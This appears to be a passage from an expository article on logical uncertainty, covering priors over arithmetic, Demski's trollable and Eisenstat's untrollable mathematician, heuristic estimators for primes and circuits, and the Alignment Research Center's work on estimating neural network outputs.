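The condition works well for ravens, because calculation cannot settle whether a particular raven is black. In arithmetic, calculation settles every simple instance, and the condition then leaves nothing to doubt. Mercier and colleagues prove that a prior that is coherent with Peano arithmetic and satisfies the Gaifman condition gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. They add quantifiers one layer at a time:

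1. A sentence without quantifiers is an equation, an inequality or a compound of these. The axioms prove it if it is true and refute it if it is false, so its probability is already 1 or 0.
2. Take "some n has F", where an agent can check F by calculation. If the claim is true, one of its instances is a theorem and implies it, so its probability is 1. If it is false, all its instances have probability 0, and so does every finite disjunction of them. By the Gaifman condition, the claim also has probability 0.
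3. "Every n has F" is the negation of "some n lacks F", so its probability matches its truth value too.
4. The argument then repeats for properties F that contain quantifiers themselves.

An agent with such a prior would know from the start whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mercier and colleagues also show that it is easy to adopt the Gaifman condition without noticing. It follows from the ordinary laws of probability if the agent considers only models whose objects all have names from one fixed, countable list.

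No program can approximate these priors, even with unlimited time, because no formula can define arithmetical truth. In 2013, Will Sawin and Demski had found that a much weaker requirement also causes problems. They considered agents that become certain, in the limit, of every true claim of the form "every n has F", where F is a property the agent can check by calculation. Goldbach's conjecture has this form. They proved that if a program can compute the agent's probabilities in the limit, and some plausible coherence conditions hold, the agent will give arbitrarily low probabilities to some short truths of the form "for every m there is an n such that...". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose workshop led to the proof, announced the result in *New report* (2014).

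"In the limit" means that the program produces a sequence of estimates for each sentence, and the sequence converges to the sentence's probability. One can prove the result with a sentence S that refers to the estimates of its own probability: "the estimates for S fall below 0.01 infinitely often". Gödel's methods allow arithmetic to express such sentences.

1. Suppose S is false. Then from some stage onwards, every estimate for S is at least 0.01.
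2. This is a true claim about every later stage, and an agent can check each stage by calculation. The agent therefore gives the claim probability 1 in the limit. The claim contradicts S, so S has probability 0.
3. The estimates for S must then converge to 0, so they eventually stay below 0.01. This contradicts step 1, so S is true.
4. Since S is true, infinitely many of its estimates are below 0.01, and their limit cannot be higher than 0.01.

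The same argument works for any positive number in place of 0.01. It also shows directly that no program can approximate a coherent prior that satisfies the Gaifman condition. S is the sentence that after every stage m there is a later estimate below 0.01. Each instance is true and provable by calculation, so each has probability 1. The Gaifman condition would therefore give S probability 1, instead of at most 0.01.

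### What a program can compute without it

Dropping the Gaifman condition makes approximation possible. Demski gives a program that estimates P(A) by building theories at random. After drawing each sentence, it searches for a contradiction for a limited time and removes the sentence if it finds one. It stops when A or "not A" is in the theory, records which, and starts a new theory with a slightly longer time limit. Any contradiction can be found in finite time, so theories with undetected contradictions become rarer as the limit grows. The proportion of theories that contain A converges to P(A).

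Mercier and colleagues build a prior without random draws. They go through a fixed list of all sentences and add each one to the axioms, unless the theory so far refutes it, in which case they add its negation. Sentences in the finished theory have probability 1 and all others have probability 0. A program can start by guessing that each sentence belongs in the theory and correct its guesses as it finds contradictions, changing its answer for each sentence only finitely many times. This prior leaves no room for doubt or learning, but an average of several such priors, each starting from different empirical claims, leaves room for both. The order of the list also matters here. If the axioms and the sentences added earlier don't settle A, whichever of A and "not A" comes first on the list gets probability 1.

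No program can calculate every probability in a coherent prior over arithmetic to whatever accuracy the agent asks for. A program that could do this could also build a complete theory. For the first sentence on the list, it would calculate the probabilities of the sentence and its negation more and more precisely until it found that one of them was above 0, and add that one to the theory. It would do the same for each later sentence, requiring the new choice and all earlier ones to have positive probability together. At least one option would always work, because the two combined probabilities add up to the probability of the earlier choices, which is positive. The result would be a complete and consistent theory that includes the axioms of arithmetic and that a program can list. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no such theory exists.

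A program also cannot produce estimates that approach the probabilities only from below, each a guaranteed minimum. If it could, subtracting the minimum for "not A" from 1 would give a maximum for A. The minimum and maximum for A would close in on P(A), so the agent could calculate P(A) to any accuracy.

Mercier and colleagues conclude that limit computability is useless to finite beings, because the agent never knows how close its current estimate is. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) make a related criticism in *Inductive Coherence*. A program could be coherent in the limit even if it gave arbitrary probabilities to a claim about a digit of pi until it had calculated the digit, then switched to 1 or 0. The paper therefore also requires the program to recognise patterns before it finds the proofs. For example, if a fast program lists pairs of provably equivalent sentences, the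 difference between the probabilities given to the two sentences in a pair must shrink to 0 along the list, even if the proofs of equivalence become very long.

To meet this requirement, the paper modifies Demski's prior by drawing computer programs instead of sentences. Each program outputs a list of sentences, possibly infinite, and the agent adds the whole list if it is consistent with its theory so far. The agent can thus adopt all of the infinitely many axioms of Peano arithmetic in one draw. This improves the estimates over time, but it still places no bound on the error at a given stage.

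### Trolling a mathematician

A more modest agent could start with a computable prior that respects only the connectives, and condition on each theorem as someone proves it. Demski argues in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that an adversary can then push the agent's belief in an unsettled claim up and down as far as he likes without telling it anything false. The simplest version of the proof, mainly due to Scott Garrabrant, assumes that the prior gives no theorem probability 0 and that the claim's probability is strictly between 0 and 1.

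1. There is a theorem t with P(t given x) ≤ 1/2. Otherwise every theorem would have a probability above 1/2 given x, and every refutable sentence a probability below 1/2. The prior would then provide a program that always gives an answer, says "yes" to every theorem and says "no" to every refutable sentence. Logicians have proved that no such program exists.
2. The adversary, or "troll", finds such a t and proves "if x, then t". This is a theorem because t is.
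3. The agent conditions on the implication. It drops the cases where x is true and t is false, which make up at least half of the weight of x. It drops none of the cases where x is false. The odds of x therefore fall by at least half.
4. The new probabilities meet the same assumptions as the old ones, so the troll can repeat the trick with another theorem.

If x starts at even odds, ten such proofs lower its probability to 1/1,025 or less. To raise it again, the troll applies the same method to "not x". He can keep moving the probability between nearly 0 and nearly 1 until someone proves or refutes x, or forever if the axioms do not settle it.

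The individual steps look like ordinary reasoning. For example, Demski remarks that learning of the Banach–Tarski theorem may reduce someone's belief in the axiom of choice. The theorem uses the axiom to show that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. The agent can also mislead itself in this way, without an enemy, by looking for proofs in an unfortunate order.

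Demski had earlier proposed that the agent condition on "t is provable" rather than on t, so that it would respond to a new proof in a way it would have approved of beforehand. He shows that a troll can exploit that agent too, although the conditions on x are slightly different. This agent obeys GLS, a logic of provability that includes the principle that whatever is provable is true. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence* he calls this a highly questionable model of bounded rationality. His post *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* argues that a troll with less computing power, who cannot find theorems that halve the odds, can still succeed. Smaller reductions also add up, and 69 proofs that each lower the odds by one per cent will halve them.

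Demski reports a suggestion that the agent ignores how it came by its information. Someone watching another person pick coloured balls out of a pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether that person picks at random or chooses the colours. The agent conditions on the truth of each theorem, but it doesn't model which theorems it was likely to see.

### A prior over the order of proofs

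*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that avoids the problem. Like Demski's prior, it draws sentences at random and discards any that contradict earlier ones, but it checks only for propositional consistency. Its main innovation is to treat the order of the draws as the order in which the agent will learn things. When the agent learns a theorem, it conditions on that sentence having come next, not just on its being true.

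With the list of six sentences, an agent that learns only that "not both" is in the theory gives A a probability of (9/16 − 1/3)/(2/3) = 11/32. An agent that learns that "not both" came up first gives A 3/8, as in the last row before the averages. The first agent's probability is lower because it also counts theories in which "not A" came up early and "not both" was added later as a consequence.

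Let m(x) be the chance of drawing x in a single draw, before any rejections. Suppose that the theorems so far neither imply nor contradict x as far as the connectives show. The next draw may then be x, and because the agent redraws whenever it rejects a sentence, the chance of this is at least m(x). So P(x) ≥ m(x). The same argument for "not x" gives P(not x) ≥ m(not x). Therefore, whatever the troll has proved so far,

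m(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ 1 − m(not x)

If m(x) and m(not x) are both 0.01, the troll cannot move P(x) outside the range from 0.01 to 0.99.

In practice the probability may stay well above the minimum. The probability of the claim A with ten consequences fell to 1/1,025 when the agent conditioned a fair prior on all ten implications. Suppose instead that the agent draws with equal chances from A, the ten consequences, the ten implications and the negations of all these, and that the implications are the first ten theorems. When k consequences are still open, 2k + 2 draws matter. One makes A true, k + 1 make it false, and the other k each make a consequence true and leave A open. The probability of A at that point is therefore Pk = (1 + k × P(k−1))/(2k + 2), with P0 = 1/2. This gives 3/8 for one consequence, 7/24 for two and about 1/11 for ten. So A still becomes less probable as the agent discovers more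 consequences, but much more slowly than when the agent conditions a fair prior.

A program can approximate this prior as closely as desired. It can check propositional consistency with a truth table, and it can estimate in advance roughly how long it will take to settle x. If m(x) and m(not x) are both 0.01, each draw has at least a 0.02 chance of settling x, so the chance that x is still open after 228 draws is below one per cent. The prior is not coherent until the agent has learned all the theorems, so a program can compute it without contradicting the impossibility result for coherent priors. Until then, the prior may give positive weight to arithmetical impossibilities that a truth table cannot detect.

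The probabilities also converge, even for sentences that the agent never proves or refutes. For any such sentence x, some finite set of sentences is so likely to be drawn that the draws will almost certainly settle x before producing a sentence outside the set. The set has finitely many truth assignments, so the agent eventually rules out every one it ever will. After that, new theorems can barely change P(x). The limit depends only on which theorems the agent eventually learns, not on the order in which it learns them.

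A reader's comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn presentation of the result, points out that the bounds strongly restrict belief in only a few sentences. The chances m(x) add up to 1, so fewer than 100 sentences can have one above 0.01. For all the others, the bounds allow belief to fall below 0.01, or to swing almost the whole way between 0 and 1 before it settles. Another commenter replied that such beliefs are not arbitrary, since they still come from a probability distribution and eventually converge. That is true, but convergence with no deadline is little help to an agent that has to bet next week. The agent also fails to learn from the troll's behaviour. It expects the next theorem to come from the original drawing distribution, however one-sided the theorems so far have been.

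Eisenstat's prior also treats some sentences as atomic, because its propositional test ignores whatever follows a quantifier. Even "for every x, x = x" and "for every y, y = y" are separate atoms, unconnected until a theorem links them.

Appel proposes a generalisation in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* that lets the agent learn further constraints. A constraint is a program that reads a list of sentences and accepts or rejects it within a time limit. Propositional consistency is one example. Another is a rule that rejects any list that contradicts the output of a trusted program. Each round works as follows:

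1. Draw a program at random and add it to a pool if it accepts all the sentences so far within its time limit.
2. Draw a sentence A. Have every program in the pool test both the list with A added and the list with "not A" added, and remove any program that runs out of time or rejects both.
3. Some programs accept only A and others only "not A". Choose between the two sentences at random, in proportion to the total weight of the programs on each side.
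4. Add the chosen sentence to the list and remove the programs that rejected it.

If the agent updates on real theorems, a constraint that always holds will stay in the pool once it enters, while competing constraints drop out as they fail. The agent can thus come to trust a program whose output it cannot check. It can also doubt a long formula whose truth table it has no time to complete, which Eisenstat's prior does not allow.

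Appel gives only informal arguments for most of these properties, and he later found a problem. A constraint may accept every sentence so far and then reject both A and "not A". The procedure removes any constraint that does this, so the agent comes to expect a rule that has always held to fail eventually. Appel suggests letting the process stop when a constraint rejects both sentences and rescaling the probabilities of A and "not A" so that they add up to 1, but he suspects there is a more elegant solution.

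## Independence as a default that arguments can correct

Number theorists often want estimates for claims they cannot prove. They usually treat two claims as independent unless they know of a connection, and revise the estimate when someone finds one. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) calls this default the *presumption of independence*. It starts from the same numbers as a product prior, but mathematicians then drop the assumption wherever an argument gives them something better, rather than conditioning a fixed prior.

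### Neighbouring primes

Let "n is prime" be an atom for each number n, with probability 1/ln n. Harald Cramér proposed this model in 1936, and it fits the prime number theorem, which implies that about one in ln n numbers near n is prime. If the atoms are independent, n and n + 1 are both prime with probability about 1/(ln n)². This predicts about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to a large number N. The prediction grows without limit as N grows, so under independence, with probability 1, there are infinitely many such pairs.

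The only neighbouring primes are 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the model assigned probability 1 to a false claim. Christiano and colleagues explain that such a probability covers only the uncertainty from chance, such as an unusually empty stretch of numbers, and not the possibility that someone will notice a reason why the events are related.

The model predicts just as many *twin primes*, pairs n and n + 2 that are both prime. Here parity raises the chance that both are prime, because if n is odd then so is n + 2. To correct for a prime p, we compare the true chance that p divides neither number with the chance under independence.

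| p | Chance that p divides neither n nor n + 2 | Chance under independence | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | (1/2)² = 1/4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | (2/3)² = 4/9 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 3/5 | (4/5)² = 16/25 | 15/16 |
| 7 | 5/7 | (6/7)² = 36/49 | 35/36 |

For p = 3, n cannot have remainder 0, because 3 would divide n, or remainder 1, because 3 would divide n + 2. That leaves one remainder out of three. Every larger prime also rules out two remainders, so its correction is (1 − 2/p)/(1 − 1/p)², which equals 1 − 1/(p − 1)². These factors approach 1 quickly, and the product over all primes is about 1.32. The general rule, which Pintz gives in *Cramér vs. Cramér. On Cramér's probabilistic model for primes*, is to count the remainders that any given pattern of numbers rules out for each prime. For n and n + 1, both remainders are ruled out for the prime 2, so the correction is 0 and the false prediction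 disappears.

G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood had conjectured the same factor in 1923 by a quite different method. According to the American Mathematical Society's *Why Do We Expect Lots of Twin Primes?*, the probabilistic derivation came from Lord Cherwell just after the Second World War. Ekedahl's *Prime number heuristics* (2005) compares both estimates with the actual counts.

| Numbers up to | Actual twin prime pairs | Uncorrected estimate | Corrected estimate |
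|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35 | 34 | 45 |
| 10,000 | 205 | 162 | 214 |
| 100,000 | 1,224 | 945 | 1,248 |
| 1,000,000 | 8,169 | 6,246 | 8,247 |
| 10,000,000 | 58,980 | 44,499 | 58,753 |

Below one million, the uncorrected estimate is about 24 per cent too low and the corrected one is about 1 per cent too high. (OEIS's *Number of twin prime pairs below 10^n* confirms the count of pairs, and The Prime Pages' *Twin Primes* gives a corrected estimate of 8,248, using an integral instead of a sum.) Below 1,000 the uncorrected estimate happens to be closer, so a sound correction can make a particular estimate worse. The corrected formula is still a conjecture, and nobody has even proved that there are infinitely many twin primes.

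### Choosing the atoms for primality

The same atoms make Goldbach's conjecture look almost certain. There are about 500,000 ways to write one million as a sum of two numbers, and each has a probability of at least about 1/191 that both numbers are prime, so we should expect more than 2,600 pairs of primes. The chance of finding none is below 1 in 10^1000, and it shrinks so fast for larger numbers that the chance of any exception above a million is negligible. A computer can check the smaller cases. Yet the fair prior over ten classes of even numbers gave this conjecture a probability of 1/1,024. Both calculations assume independence, the first between claims that different numbers are prime and the second between parts of the conjecture.

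One can also take the more basic sentence "p divides n" as the atom, with probability 1/p. Primality is then a compound that can be written in at least two ways. A number n above 1 is prime if no smaller prime divides it or, equivalently, if no prime up to √n divides it, since a composite number always has a prime factor in that range. Ekedahl shows that, under independence, the first condition gives a probability of about 0.56/ln n and the second gives about 1.12/ln n, twice as much.

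The longer list gives a poor estimate because its extra tests are redundant. A number that has passed every test up to √n cannot fail a later one, but assuming independence gives it a chance of failing each one. Dropping the extra tests removes most of the error. The estimate from the shorter list is still 12 per cent too high, because divisibility by different primes is exactly independent only over complete cycles of remainders, and a cycle for all the primes up to √n is far longer than n.

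Christiano and colleagues start from the longer list and get 1/ln n, the correct value. They use the estimate itself, rather than the actual list of smaller primes, to determine how common the smaller primes are, and solve for a self-consistent density. The same independence assumption has now led to three different answers.

Ekedahl's derivation of the twin prime factor avoids this trouble by comparing n and n + 2 with two unrelated numbers of about the same size. The error in the basic probability should affect both cases the same way and cancel. Ekedahl only hopes that it does, but the counts suggest he is right.

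Cramér's own atoms also give wrong predictions for short intervals. The model predicts about (ln x)^2 primes between x and x + (ln x)^3. In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that the actual number is higher by at least a fixed percentage for some arbitrarily large values of x, and lower by at least that percentage for others. Pintz found another contradiction that affects essentially all models of this type with independent variables.

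*Large prime gaps and probabilistic models* (Banks, Ford and Tao, 2019) randomizes remainders instead. For each prime p below some bound, its model picks one of the p possible remainders on division by p at random and removes every number that has it. The surviving numbers represent the primes. For p = 2 this removes either all the even numbers or all the odd ones, so two consecutive numbers never both survive, and the model needs no separate correction for evenness. In the terms used here, the choices of remainder are the new atoms, and "n survives" is a compound.

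### What a heuristic estimator does

Christiano and colleagues want one general method instead of a separate model for each topic. They define a *heuristic estimator* as an efficient program that takes a formal expression for a quantity and a set of arguments, and returns a best guess at the quantity's value. The probability of a claim is the estimate for a quantity that is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The estimator gives an answer even without any arguments, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a complete proof. Later arguments can overturn the estimator's answer, but the estimator does not search for those arguments itself.

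The paper asks for six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates are linear. For example, the estimate of X + Y is the sum of the estimates of X and Y.
- Anyone with a proof that X is at least 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of X from being negative, no matter which other arguments the estimator has.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
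- If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

The fourth and sixth properties are informal, because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "related" precisely. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that had all six properties. The twin primes below 1,000 illustrate why they do not require every argument to improve the estimate.

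Fermat's last theorem illustrates how an estimator is meant to behave. The theorem states that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is a whole number above 2. For n = 4, assuming independence gives a 2.8 per cent chance that a solution exists. Checking the case where a is 6 and b is no larger lowers the estimate to 2.3 per cent. Any multiple of a solution is also a solution, so it is enough to consider solutions without a common factor, which lowers the estimate to 1.4 per cent. Sums of two fourth powers and single fourth powers both cluster at the lower end of the relevant range, and accounting for this raises the estimate to 1.7 per cent. Accounting for their remainders on division by 5 raises it to 2.2 per cent.

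For n = 3, the default predicts a solution with probability 1, but there is none. A formula turns any solution into a larger one, and every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. The default fails because it treats the existence of solutions for different values of a as independent.

In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a related equation, a^4 + b^4 + c^4 = d^4, has no solutions. The independence assumption predicts infinitely many, spaced very far apart. Noam Elkies disproved Euler's conjecture in 1988. Christiano and colleagues also sampled a list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75 per cent of them. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because without formal rules nobody can say how often equally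 convincing arguments support false conclusions.

### Tracking correlations through a circuit

To study estimators in a simpler setting, the paper turns to circuits, which compute an output from their inputs through a fixed series of gates. One example circuit takes three random bits and outputs 1 when exactly one of two AND gates outputs 1. Each AND gate outputs 1 with probability 3/8. If the gates were independent, the circuit would output 1 with probability 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64, or about 0.47. But the gates share an input and usually agree, so the true probability is 1/4.

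The method that Christiano and colleagues develop, *cumulant propagation*, works on circuits that add and multiply real numbers. The inputs are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Take a circuit that computes (z1 + z2) × (1 + z2):

1. The first factor has mean 0 and the second has mean 1.
2. Under independence, the mean of the product is 0 × 1 = 0.
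3. The factors share z2, so they tend to be high together. Their covariance, which is the mean of their product minus the product of their means, is 1.
4. Adding the covariance gives 0 + 1 = 1, which is exactly right.

In a longer circuit, the agent also needs the covariance between this product and other nodes, which depends on how three quantities vary together. A *cumulant* of several quantities is what remains of the mean of their product after subtracting the contributions of smaller groups of them. For one quantity it is the mean, and for two it is the covariance. For three quantities with mean 0, it is the mean of their product. The method works through the gates in order and sets to zero every cumulant it does not track. In this system, an argument is a list of additional cumulants to track.

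### One quantity, two circuits

The default applies to the nodes of a circuit, so two circuits that compute the same function can get different estimates. For example, let z be a single standard normal input, so the mean of z^4 is 3. One circuit computes z^4 by squaring z and then squaring the result, and another starts with z and multiplies by z three times.

| Circuit for z^4 | Tracking means and covariances | Also tracking the cumulant of z², z and z |
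|---|---|---|
| (z × z) × (z × z) | 3 | 3 |
| z × (z × (z × z)) | 1 | 3 |

In the first circuit, z² has mean 1 and variance 2, so its square has mean 1 + 2 = 3. The last gate of the second circuit multiplies z by z³. Both have mean 0, so the mean of their product is their covariance. The rules compute this covariance as 1, the variance of z times the mean of z², because they set the three-way cumulant of z², z and z to zero. That cumulant is actually 2, so an agent that tracks it gets 3 for both circuits.

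So an added argument removes the difference here. The difference always disappears if the agent tracks every cumulant that the calculation needs, because the rules at each gate are then exact. But a long circuit may need exponentially many cumulants, and if the agent tracks fewer, the estimate still depends on the form of the circuit. This is expected from Halpern and Koller's theorem that no method with default independence gives the same answers under every legitimate recoding.

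In another example from the paper, two equally natural estimates can even differ in sign. Suppose a network of one-way links gives each link a weight. A round trip visits every point once, its weight is the product of its links' weights, and the quantity of interest is the total weight of all round trips. Every round trip uses exactly one link out of each point, so one can multiply the average weights of the outgoing links at each point, then multiply by the number of possible round trips. One can equally well use incoming links. Take three points with these weights:

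| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | – |

The outgoing averages are 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and there are two round trips, so the estimate is 0.5. The incoming averages are 1, 3/2 and −1/2, which gives an estimate of −1.5. The true total is −1. Reversing every link leaves the true total unchanged but swaps the two estimates, so an agent that always uses outgoing links changes its estimate from 0.5 to −1.5.

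Christiano and colleagues combine the two estimates by treating "one link out of each point" and "one link into each point" as independent conditions on a random choice of links. The combination is better for many networks, but when a few links have most of the weight, it can be worse than ignoring both conditions. A random choice then often picks the same link twice, which violates both conditions. Correcting for repeated links usually improves the estimate greatly, but the estimate of how often repeats occur relies on another independence assumption, between links.

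An ideal estimator would settle such disagreements differently, through proofs of equality. If someone proves that X equals Y, then X − Y and Y − X are both at least 0, so linearity and respect for proofs force the two estimates to agree. These properties do not determine the common value, and they do not force agreement until someone finds the proof.

Cumulant propagation does not respect proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariances of X with Y and of Y with Z are both 0.9. If the agent has not tracked the covariance of X and Z, the method sets it to 0 and estimates the mean of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 7.2 = −1.2, although a square cannot have a negative mean. Maximum entropy would instead set the missing covariance to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives 0.42. But this repair does not extend to higher cumulants, where a maximum-entropy distribution may not exist or there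 may be no known fast way to calculate it. Replacing negative estimates with 0 breaks linearity and discards what the agent has learned.

Arguments can also mislead when someone selects them, much as the troll did with true theorems. Suppose a quantity is an infinite sum of shrinking terms whose signs look random, and each argument reveals one term. The sum may be finite, but a person who reveals only positive terms can push the estimate as high as they like. Even if an opponent reveals negative terms in turn, the estimate can still rise forever if the positive terms are rarer but twice as large. Christiano and colleagues hope that only badly behaved quantities have this problem, and concede that their project would be in doubt otherwise.

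### What later work achieved

The practical motive for this work is that, where formal proof is not feasible, researchers still want to estimate how often neural networks fail in rare but catastrophic ways and to learn why the networks make their predictions.

In his thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Neyman constructs an estimator for circuits that is linear and respects proofs. It checks which arguments are valid proofs of linear inequalities between circuits' probabilities, then finds a set of probabilities that satisfies all of them. These two properties are weak because they do not favour 1/4 for "A and B" over the other possible values when the agent has proved only that A and B each have probability 1/2.

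Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, propose the further principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Consider the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. Without information about the digits, a sensible estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and proofs of all twenty digits bring it to the true value, 78. The principle requires that, before the estimator sees a proof, its guess at its own later estimate is also 90. One difficulty is that a program could meet this requirement by treating questions about its own output as a special case.

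The paper therefore also considers *accuracy*, which roughly requires the errors to average to zero over a chosen distribution of expressions. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues prove that, for the mean product of several correlated normal variables, computing a simple linear estimator that is accurate is at least as hard as counting the truth assignments that satisfy an arbitrary formula. They conjecture that no accurate estimator is practical to compute for this problem. Accuracy would not guarantee matching estimates for two ways of writing the same quantity either, since an overestimate of one can offset an underestimate of the other.

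In 2025 the Alignment Research Center, where the 2022 paper originated, turned to a more concrete goal. The center's *Competing with sampling* describes it as estimating a network's average output at least as well as random sampling can, but by deduction from the network's structure. Suppose an estimator whose default is 0 checks 100 of the 2^n possible inputs and gets an output of 1 each time. Sampling would suggest an average of 1, but a deductive estimator should answer 100/2^n, because it has found no reason for the other inputs to give 1 as well. The center has no formal definition of "deductive" in this sense.

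*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reaches this goal in one case, simple layered networks with random weights, by using a refined form of cumulant propagation. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, if each layer has n units and the number of layers is fixed, the method matches the error of sampling in about 1/n of the time. In tests with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations that sampling did, but it often took longer to run because nobody had optimised the code. The guarantee holds on average over random weights as n grows, so it does not cover every individual network.

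Random weights keep the higher cumulants small, so zero is a good default for them. Training can make particular higher cumulants important, and the estimator then needs advice about which ones to track. The Alignment Research Center expects this step to be much harder. It would consider matching sampling on a 432-parameter network from *AlgZoo*, its collection of very small trained networks, a major breakthrough.
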